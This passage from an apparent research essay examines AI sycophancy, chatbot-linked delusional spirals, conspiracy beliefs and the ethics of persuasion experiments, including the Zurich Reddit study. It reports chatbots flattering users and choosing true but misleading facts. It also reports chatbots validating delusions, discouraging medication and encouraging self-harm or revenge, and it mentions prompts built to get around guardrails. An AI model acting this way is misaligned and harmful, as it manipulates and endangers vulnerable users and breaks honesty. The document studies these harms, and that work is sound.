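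OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the model's previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over such problems even if users liked the model.

This is good evidence that chatbots are under similar pressure to feeds, because OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of what users liked than to the judgement of people who had noticed a problem. But OpenAI reversed the change within days, whereas YouTube recommended conspiracy videos for years. The update's sycophancy was also unusually blatant. Milder sycophancy is common and would be easier to miss. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test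 of medical and mathematical questions in which models gave way to the user in 58.2% of cases and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7%.

Competition could still make chatbots more sycophantic if that is what users want. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged their views, and considered the agreeable ones unbiased. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people enjoyed a chatbot less, and thought it less useful, when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. The results are compatible if people like about as much agreement as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

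### Whether agreeable chatbots make people more extreme

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The change in attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not explain the change.

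The researchers instructed these chatbots to be agreeable or disagreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard models in the same study had no effect on attitudes. Their own experiment suggests that ordinary AI advice can even bring people closer together. In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without a chat.

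The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't push them apart either.

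Their explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot despite its bias. Someone who expects flattery can discount the praise and still notice a relevant fact or an objection they had missed. People who used AI less than once a week converged less, perhaps because they had not learned to discount the flattery.

These results are reassuring about everyday decisions but less so about conspiracy theories. Few people have their identity invested in how they split money with a stranger, and each decision involved only one short chat. Chatbots may also do more harm when they are the only source of evidence about a question. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they had been right and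 less willing to repair the relationship. The chatbot had heard only their side, so it had no independent facts to correct them with.

Batista and Griffiths tested how a chatbot's choice of evidence affects learning. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence. A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both the narrow guess and the true rule, so it seems to confirm the guess without really testing it.

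| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Behaved as it normally would | 5.9% |

The standard chatbot was about as unhelpful as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. The chatbot that praised people did no worse than the standard one. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts change attitudes more than validation does. Removing a chatbot's compliments would therefore not be enough if it still selected evidence to suit the user.

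### How a false belief can grow

A chatbot can make people overconfident even if they reason perfectly, provided they don't know how it selects its evidence. Suppose 70 of 100 people guess one rule and 30 guess another. If the chatbot gives each person examples that fit their own guess, all 100 will eventually become almost certain they are right, and the split will still be 70 to 30. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. On average the group learns nothing, but each member feels the evidence has confirmed their view.

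*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a false belief grows over 100 rounds of conversation. The simulated user starts with a 50% belief in a false claim, for example that vaccines are dangerous. In each round, she voices an opinion on the claim, with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot tells her one of two facts, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced.

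Each fact in the simulation is 1.5 times as likely to support a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds on the false claim by 1.5 whenever a fact supports it, and divides them by 1.5 whenever a fact supports the truth. Starting from even odds, she passes 99% confidence in the false claim once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. It happened in about half of the conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round, and hardly ever with an impartial one.

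Banning invented facts reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. In the simulation, each true fact has a 40% chance of misleadingly supporting the false claim. When the user voices that claim, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can support it whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). It can therefore strengthen the user's false belief without lying, by choosing true facts that mislead.

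Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. She spiralled much less, and she soon noticed when a chatbot flattered her constantly. But a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did. She was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that used only true facts than to one that made things up, probably because the first one's bias was harder to detect.

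The simulation shows that spirals don't require stupidity or mental illness, but it doesn't show how common they are. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, and she discusses vaccines for 100 rounds, which few people would do.

Some real users talk for much longer than that. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Another AI model labeled the messages and agreed with human judges 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. In one message, a chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

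When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who were already absorbed in the conversation may also have prompted them.

Because all 19 people had reported harm, the logs can't show how often chatbots have this effect. Moore and colleagues also had no comparison group, so the chatbots may have been just as sycophantic with people who came to no harm. Few of the beliefs were conspiracy theories in the usual sense. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, about faster-than-light travel for example, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. Three felt that someone was watching them, and one believed that OpenAI was committing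 genocide against sentient AIs.

### What chatbots say about conspiracy theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 test of seven chatbots, in which researchers posed as a casually curious user and asked about five old conspiracy theories and four recent ones. The chatbots usually called the theory a conspiracy theory and answered it with facts. They gave factual rebuttals slightly more often to questions that assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" (78%), than to neutral questions (73%), so they did not simply adopt the user's assumption.

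There were exceptions among these models, all of which are now obsolete. All the chatbots tended to present several possibilities about the Kennedy assassination without committing to one. A version of xAI's Grok in "Fun Mode" joked about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, and directed people who asked about 9/11 to websites that promote the conspiracy theory. Google's Gemini refused to answer 36 of the questions, most of them about politics.

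In July 2026, the American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, to test newer models. They asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots also failed less often than search engines, where a search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

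Other tests are less encouraging. NewsGuard (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) still put the figure above 28% in January 2026. These tests are harder than NPR's because they include malicious prompts designed to get around guardrails, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Axios adds that in 2024 most chatbots declined questions about news and politics, which kept them from repeating falsehoods but also from correcting them. Those refusals probably account for part of the increase.

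Some of the errors seem to result from a lack of good sources rather than from sycophancy. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked about false claims circulating online, sometimes even after it had published a correction. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which AI tools made more errors when unreliable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Chatbots may therefore be least dependable in the first hours after an assassination or a disaster, when new conspiracy theories often appear.

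None of these tests included a long conversation. A chatbot might correct someone who asks once whether the moon landings were fake but give in to someone who argues with it every night for a month. FitzGerald and colleagues warn that committed believers might keep asking until they get the answer they want.

### Whether conversation has a stronger effect

Conversation seems to change beliefs more than a page of text does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments run in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about these events, compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something unrelated. Some but not all analyses also found less belief in other conspiracy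 theories one to two months later.

In these experiments the AI argued against the theories, but models have also promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they refuted them. The fourth premise is therefore plausible when a single conversation is compared with a single page. But some people scroll through feeds for hours a day and see their friends approve of what they read, and no experiment has compared a year of that with a year of talking to a chatbot.

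### Differences between feeds and chatbots

A feed can recommend only what someone has already made. A man who suspects that his colleagues are plotting to get him fired won't find a video about it on YouTube, but a chatbot can write him a detailed case based on their emails. Batista and Griffiths consider this a "qualitatively different dynamic" from that of search engines and social media.

Such a case is harder to challenge because it is made in private. Viewers can dispute a public video in the comments, and researchers can count how often YouTube recommends it, but nobody else sees the chatbot's reply unless the user shares it. Moore and colleagues therefore had to rely on volunteers, while researchers auditing YouTube could collect its recommendations every day for over a year.

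Other differences favour chatbots. YouTube's videos came from millions of people, some of whom profited from conspiracy theories. A chatbot's developer trains the system that writes every answer, so it can change how the chatbot responds to a theory without finding and removing thousands of videos. For example, the developer can constrain the chatbot to tell the truth. Costello and colleagues concluded that AI can promote conspiracy theories effectively without such a constraint. A chatbot can also respond to a believer's particular reasons, whereas a feed can at best place a correction next to the video.

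The same control lets a developer or a government decide what counts as an error, and it doesn't extend to open-weight models. A developer also can't fix a problem it hasn't noticed. OpenAI noticed the problem with the GPT-4o update because users complained, but people in a delusional spiral often think the chatbot is helping them, so they may not complain.

### How much of the argument survives

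History gives little reason to expect chatbots to convert large numbers of people to conspiracy theories. Feeds have not been shown to do so, and today's chatbots usually correct the well-known theories that feeds once recommended. The comparison is more useful as a warning about unintended harm. Companies trained both feeds and chatbots on signs that users were satisfied, and both learned to give some users things that were bad for them.

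The people most at risk are probably those who spend weeks discussing an idea of their own that nobody else has had a chance to refute. Averages could easily hide harm to them, as they could in the experiments on feeds. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that AI advice brings people together could hold even with a few users developing badly mistaken beliefs. As OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a post that Chandra and colleagues quote, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Nobody knows whether the true share is anywhere near 0.1%. To estimate it, researchers would need a random sample of long conversations, and only the AI companies have those.

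## The harms of AI-induced false beliefs

An AI system that talks someone into a falsehood can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to the person's reasoning, whatever they end up believing. Outcome harm is the damage the new belief causes, to them or to others. El-Sayed and colleagues drew this distinction because AI companies' policies dealt mostly with outcomes, which are hard to foresee. For example, advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is underweight.

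### Process harm and outcome harm

Either harm can occur without the other:

| What the chatbot does | Process harm | Outcome harm |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a letter to convince a man that Napoleon was afraid of cats | Yes | No |
| Invents a study to convince a smoker that smoking causes cancer, and he quits | Yes | No, he benefits |
| Uses sound evidence to persuade a woman to eat better, and she develops an eating disorder | No | Yes |
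| Invents laboratory results to convince a man that aircraft are poisoning the air, and he spends his savings on filters | Yes | Yes |

The man who is wrong about Napoleon loses nothing he would notice, but he would probably object if he found out about the letter. El-Sayed and colleagues follow the common philosophical view that manipulation is wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong, as they may in the smoker's case. Still, the smoker believes the truth only because the chatbot happened to argue for it, and an equally convincing fake study could have persuaded him that smoking was safe. If he discovers that the study was fake, he may start to doubt the real ones too.

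Akbulut and colleagues go further, arguing that manipulation always causes process harm, even when it fails. This is hard to accept, because a woman who notices that a chatbot is trying to make her feel guilty, and ignores it, has reasoned well. Failed attempts are still worth recording, since the same tactic may work on someone else.

El-Sayed and colleagues also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, since people who can't reason properly make worse choices. This is plausible, but whether it happens depends on what the manipulator wants. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so the harm can't be reliably estimated from the tactics alone.

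### From conspiracy belief to action

A false belief usually has to change what someone does before it harms anyone else. People who believe conspiracy theories about vaccines are less willing to vaccinate, but a general distrust of doctors could explain both the belief and the reluctance. A 2014 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas tested whether exposure to the theories reduces willingness to vaccinate. Participants who read material promoting them were less willing than a control group to vaccinate an imaginary child against an invented disease. Conspiracy theories can therefore lower people's intention to vaccinate, at least for a few minutes, but the study did not test whether anyone skipped a real vaccination.

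Violence is harder to study experimentally, so the evidence comes from particular attacks. According to Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that spread in 2016, senior Democrats were running a child abuse ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington. That December, Edgar Maddison Welch drove there from North Carolina with a rifle to rescue the children. He fired it inside, found no children and surrendered without having hurt anyone. The link between belief and action is unusually clear in this case, since only the theory explains why he searched that restaurant. Yet about a third of Americans have agreed in polls that elites run a child sex trafficking ring, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone.

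In the spring of 2020, arsonists in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts amid claims that 5G mobile networks caused or spread Covid-19. Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 Britons that year and found that those who believed the 5G theories tended to be angrier, and that angrier people were more likely to consider violence justified. The link was strongest among the most paranoid. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the theories made people angry or attracted people who were already angry. Either way, the theory better explains why the arsonists chose phone masts than why they turned to violence.

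The experiments with AI also suggest that belief and action are only loosely connected. Models that raised belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 points barely increased people's willingness to post in its favour. In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

How much harm a false belief causes depends on what acting on it involves. Suppose that one believer in ten million turns violent. A chatbot that created a million new believers would then cause a tenth of an attack on average. If one in ten believers in a theory about vaccines refused a vaccine, a million new believers would produce 100,000 refusals. Refusing a vaccine takes no planning or courage, so false beliefs about health are more likely to cause large-scale harm.

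### Misleading vaccine stories on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, estimated damage of this kind. They ran experiments in which people saw stories about Covid-19 vaccines and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. From the results they predicted the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of people who saw the link:

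total effect = effect per view × number of views.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions more per view, but few people saw them. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". More than 50 million people saw it, over six times the views of all the flagged stories combined. The headline was accurate, but it suggested that the vaccine had killed him and didn't indicate how rare such deaths were. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, the total effect of unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines was 46 times that of the flagged misinformation.

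In an exploratory calculation, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated without this unflagged content. They assumed that the effects of a brief experiment last in real life and that intentions translate into vaccinations. The comparison between flagged and unflagged stories is more reliable, because errors in these assumptions would affect both similarly.

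A popular AI assistant has a large audience, like the *Tribune* and unlike an obscure page claiming that vaccines contain microchips. If it answered questions about vaccines with true but alarming cases, a form of paltering, fact-checkers looking for false statements would not flag its answers. It could still prevent more vaccinations than a chatbot that told wild lies to a few thousand people.

### Delusions and chatbots

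The most serious harms that people attribute to chatbots involve delusions, which are beliefs that someone keeps despite strong evidence against them. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, and then slept for about five hours in six nights. During that time he talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. ChatGPT wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it suggested that he didn't fit the description because he was "checking in, wanting care". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug. He recovered after several weeks of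 treatment.

The transcript shows that ChatGPT endorsed the man's delusions, and he said its advice affected what he did. But Shah and Morrin call its contribution to his illness speculative and consider the drugs a more likely cause.

Other case reports are similarly ambiguous. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she arrived at hospital with a low fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so she may have been physically ill. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who seems to have believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot probably didn't start his illness, but it could have made the illness harder to treat.

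Researchers have also tried to count such cases. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Danish psychiatrists searched hospital records and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental illness. The records covered roughly 54,000 patients, according to Futurism, but only 181 notes mentioned chatbots, and staff may not have asked most patients about them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from people who described harm. The researchers judged that 102 involved delusions and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 59. About a third of the reports mentioned earlier mental illness. Chandra and colleagues cite a support group's count of almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases.

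The largest number comes from OpenAI and is cited by Shah and Morrin. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them ill, because both conditions are much older than chatbots and any product with 800 million weekly users will have many users with them.

None of these counts includes a comparison with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that a chatbot and its user might reinforce each other's false claims, or that the user's delusions might have developed in much the same way without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Comparing hospital admissions before and after a company made its model less sycophantic would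 provide better evidence, if enough patients used that model.

The evidence that chatbots have responded badly to people in crisis is much clearer. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of them. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33.3%. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he thought it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, taking it "with her beside you". These responses were dangerous whether or not the chatbot had caused the delusion.

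### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Many people who say that ChatGPT harmed them have sued. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), for example, Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusion that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged paranoia and delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to manipulate users and make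 them dependent. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026).

OpenAI responded that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), the company said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The average could be that low even if a few teenagers spent most of the night on it. In a separate case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI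 answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

All these claims are allegations. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so their accusations are not eight independent findings. A victory might not settle whether ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis, since a state could win by proving only that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. The cases may still produce useful evidence, because courts can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents that researchers can't get.

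Florida, which had sued in June, alleged more broadly that "users have lost critical thinking skills", as quoted in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, finds that people who rely too much on chatbots tend to perform worse on cognitive and academic measures. But students who are already struggling may also rely on chatbots more.

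### Harms to public knowledge

Persuasive AI could also harm people it never deceives, by giving them good reason to distrust convincing arguments. Suppose someone hears 100 arguments for true claims and 100 for false ones, and is convinced by 80 of the arguments for true claims and 20 of those for false ones. Then 80% of the arguments that convince them are for true claims. If AI makes the arguments for false claims equally convincing, that share drops to 80 out of 160, or 50%. This person could then no longer judge whether a claim was true by whether the argument for it convinced them, and they would be sensible to ignore sound arguments along with bad ones.

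Real people can check facts and consider who is speaking, so they don't have to rely only on how convincing an argument feels. But there is some evidence that suspicion spreads too widely. In one of the experiments on misleading AI-written articles, a warning about AI as a source reduced people's trust in AI-generated information generally without significantly protecting them from the misleading article. A campaign against AI manipulation could likewise make people doubt accurate answers without protecting them from deceptive ones.

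People who can't judge arguments for themselves may rely on a source they trust. If millions of them choose the same AI assistant, whoever controls it gains influence over all of them. ChatGPT already has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states' lawsuits.

A bias can do more harm in one widely used AI assistant than in many human advisers, whose biases partly cancel out. If 1,000 advisers each push their clients' opinions 5 points left or right at random, the average opinion typically moves by only about 0.16 points (5 ÷ √1,000). If all the clients instead consult one assistant that pushes 5 points to the left, the average moves by the full 5 points. This shift could distort an election or a policy debate even if everything the assistant said was true.

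Such influence can be accidental or deliberate. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt. Users noticed within hours because the replies were out of place. They would have been much less likely to notice a slight change in how Grok answered questions about South Africa.

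### The benefits of correction

The same abilities can prevent harm. Conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, and they had a larger effect on people's willingness to post when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one. False persuasion seems weakest at turning belief into action, so a model that corrects beliefs may have an advantage there. If misleading stories prevented anywhere near 3 million vaccinations, even a modest correction that reached as many people could save lives. Moore and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, though only compared with people on a waiting list.

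The evidence for these benefits has the same gap as the evidence for harm. The conspiracy experiments measured beliefs and intentions, so they don't show that a corrected belief led to a vaccination or prevented an attack. The people who benefit also may not be those most at risk. A parent with mild doubts about vaccines might learn something from a chatbot, but *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that contradicting people's delusions often doesn't work.

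A chatbot may help someone in a psychotic episode more by directing them to a doctor than by winning an argument with them. Shah and Morrin's patient later gave a different language model the same prompt, and it suggested that he talk to a doctor or other health professional.

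## The ethics of testing persuasion on people

The most direct way to test whether chatbots cause delusions would be to randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, but no ethics committee would approve this. Milder experiments on harmful persuasion face a weaker form of the same objection, so the rules that protect participants also limit what researchers can learn about the danger.

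### What research ethics requires

American research ethics draws heavily on the *Belmont Report* (1979), which a federal commission wrote after the exposure of the Alabama syphilis study. The report sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Researchers should therefore obtain informed consent, weigh the risks against the benefits, and select participants fairly. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only when a study has significant value and could not be done without it. Psychologists must then explain the deception to participants as soon as they reasonably can, as part of debriefing.

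These rules work well when the deception is only a means of studying something else. A psychologist might tell people they are taking a memory test when she really wants to see whether they help a stranger who drops her papers. Once she explains this, the deception is over and has done them very little harm. In a study of harmful persuasion, however, the false belief is the treatment, which makes each rule harder to apply.

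Getting informed consent is difficult because participants who know which claim is false won't believe it. They can agree to hear unspecified falsehoods, but that is a bit like agreeing to take a drug without knowing which one.

The risk is also hard to classify. Under US rules, a study poses "minimal risk" if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. People hear lies every day, so a false claim about the moon landings easily qualifies, but a false claim about a vaccine might not. The standard also changes as daily life does. If commercial chatbots came to mislead people routinely, an experiment that did the same could count as minimal risk without being any less harmful than it is now.

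Debriefing works only if an explanation removes the false belief. It also conflicts with participants' right to leave at any time, because someone who closes the browser halfway through has seen part of the argument for a false claim but not the correction.

### Why nobody can measure the feared effect directly

These strains add up to an argument that the most worrying kind of persuasion is beyond the reach of ethical experiments:

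1. The persuasive ability that people fear most would cause seriously harmful false beliefs that last.
2. Researchers may not deliberately cause such beliefs.
3. If a milder experiment causes a false belief, researchers must correct it promptly.
4. To measure how long a false belief lasts, they would have to leave it uncorrected.
5. Therefore, researchers can't directly measure the ability that people fear most.

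In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the consent form warned people that some information might be inaccurate, and the correction at the end lowered one participant's newly formed belief in chemtrails from 99 to 10. This was good for the participant, but it means nobody knows whether the belief would have lasted a week. The 2024 experiments could follow people for two months because they created no false beliefs that researchers had to correct. Comparable data on new false beliefs are missing for ethical reasons, so the gap doesn't show whether such beliefs fade.

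The second premise is the most open to challenge. It can be acceptable to cause a serious condition on purpose, as when medical researchers infect consenting volunteers with malaria to test vaccines. But those volunteers know what they will catch, and doctors have drugs that reliably cure it. A false belief can only be corrected with a better argument, so if an AI could instil beliefs that resist ordinary argument, debriefing might fail for the people who needed it most. A second AI might succeed where a human failed, but the researchers would be relying on an ability they were still testing to protect participants. Participants might also refuse the correction, because someone convinced of a conspiracy theory, unlike a malaria patient, doesn't know that anything is wrong and may see the debriefing as part of the cover-up.

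Ethics review also affects which results exist. The review committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classed the conspiracy experiments as exempt, a category for low-risk research. One American exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. An experiment that researchers expected to cause severe, lasting harm could not qualify. The absence of such harm in published experiments is therefore weak evidence that AI can't cause it.

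### How well debriefing works

Psychologists learned in the 1970s that debriefing can fail. In a 1975 study, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. They then explained that the scores meant nothing. Students with high scores still rated their own ability higher than students with low scores rated theirs. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how a first impression can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited.

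Later researchers call a similar problem the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. Corrections worked better when they supplied another cause, such as arson, presumably because readers then had another way to explain the fire. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 such studies and found that a small part of the misinformation's influence remained after correction.

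By this standard, the correction in the conspiracy experiments worked well, since it left people believing the theory less than when they began. The correcting AI also filled the gap in the story by telling the chemtrail believer what the trails in the sky really are, as well as which claims were invented.

The correction may not have fully reversed the effects of the persuasive conversations. Participants gave their final rating immediately after the correction, when they had just learned that the researchers had misled them and could easily guess the right answer. The persuasive conversations also seem to have raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. The correction dealt with specific claims about one theory, so it could have left some of this wider effect in place. The researchers did not measure general conspiracy belief again after the correction.

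A follow-up survey a month later would show whether the correction lasted. Researchers could run it ethically, because the participants have already heard the truth and would only have to say what they now believe. If many had moved back towards believing the theory, that would be a reason to stop such experiments.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers can't debrief people who never learn that they took part in an experiment. This happened on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there, although the forum's rules prohibited them.

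The team described the experiment in an anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software produced 16 possible replies to each post, and an AI judge chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and it appeared on the forum between ten minutes and three hours later.

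The team commented on 1,061 posts and discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. They also ranked the AI against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year and experts who had earned at least 30 deltas before that.

| Comments | Earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
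| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% | | |

The AI appeared to be three to six times as persuasive as people. But the team did not assign any posts to human writers, so the human figure comes from whatever comments people chose to write, including hasty ones. Thirty people may also compete for one delta on a popular post, while the AI usually entered a discussion only once. The ranking against experts partly addresses the problem of hasty comments, since experts presumably write fewer of them. People can also pick the posts they have a good answer to, which should raise the human rate. It is therefore hard to say how large the AI's advantage was, or whether the comparison is biased toward the AI or toward people.

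Discarding 55% of the posts is another problem, because people may delete a post after a discussion that went nowhere. Suppose the AI had earned no deltas on any of the deleted posts, and that these were equally common in each condition. The personalised rate would then have been

18% × 478 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 8%.

This is still well above 3%, so the deletions probably don't explain the whole gap. A delta is also a weak measure of belief, since people can award one for a minor point and nobody checked whether any change of view lasted.

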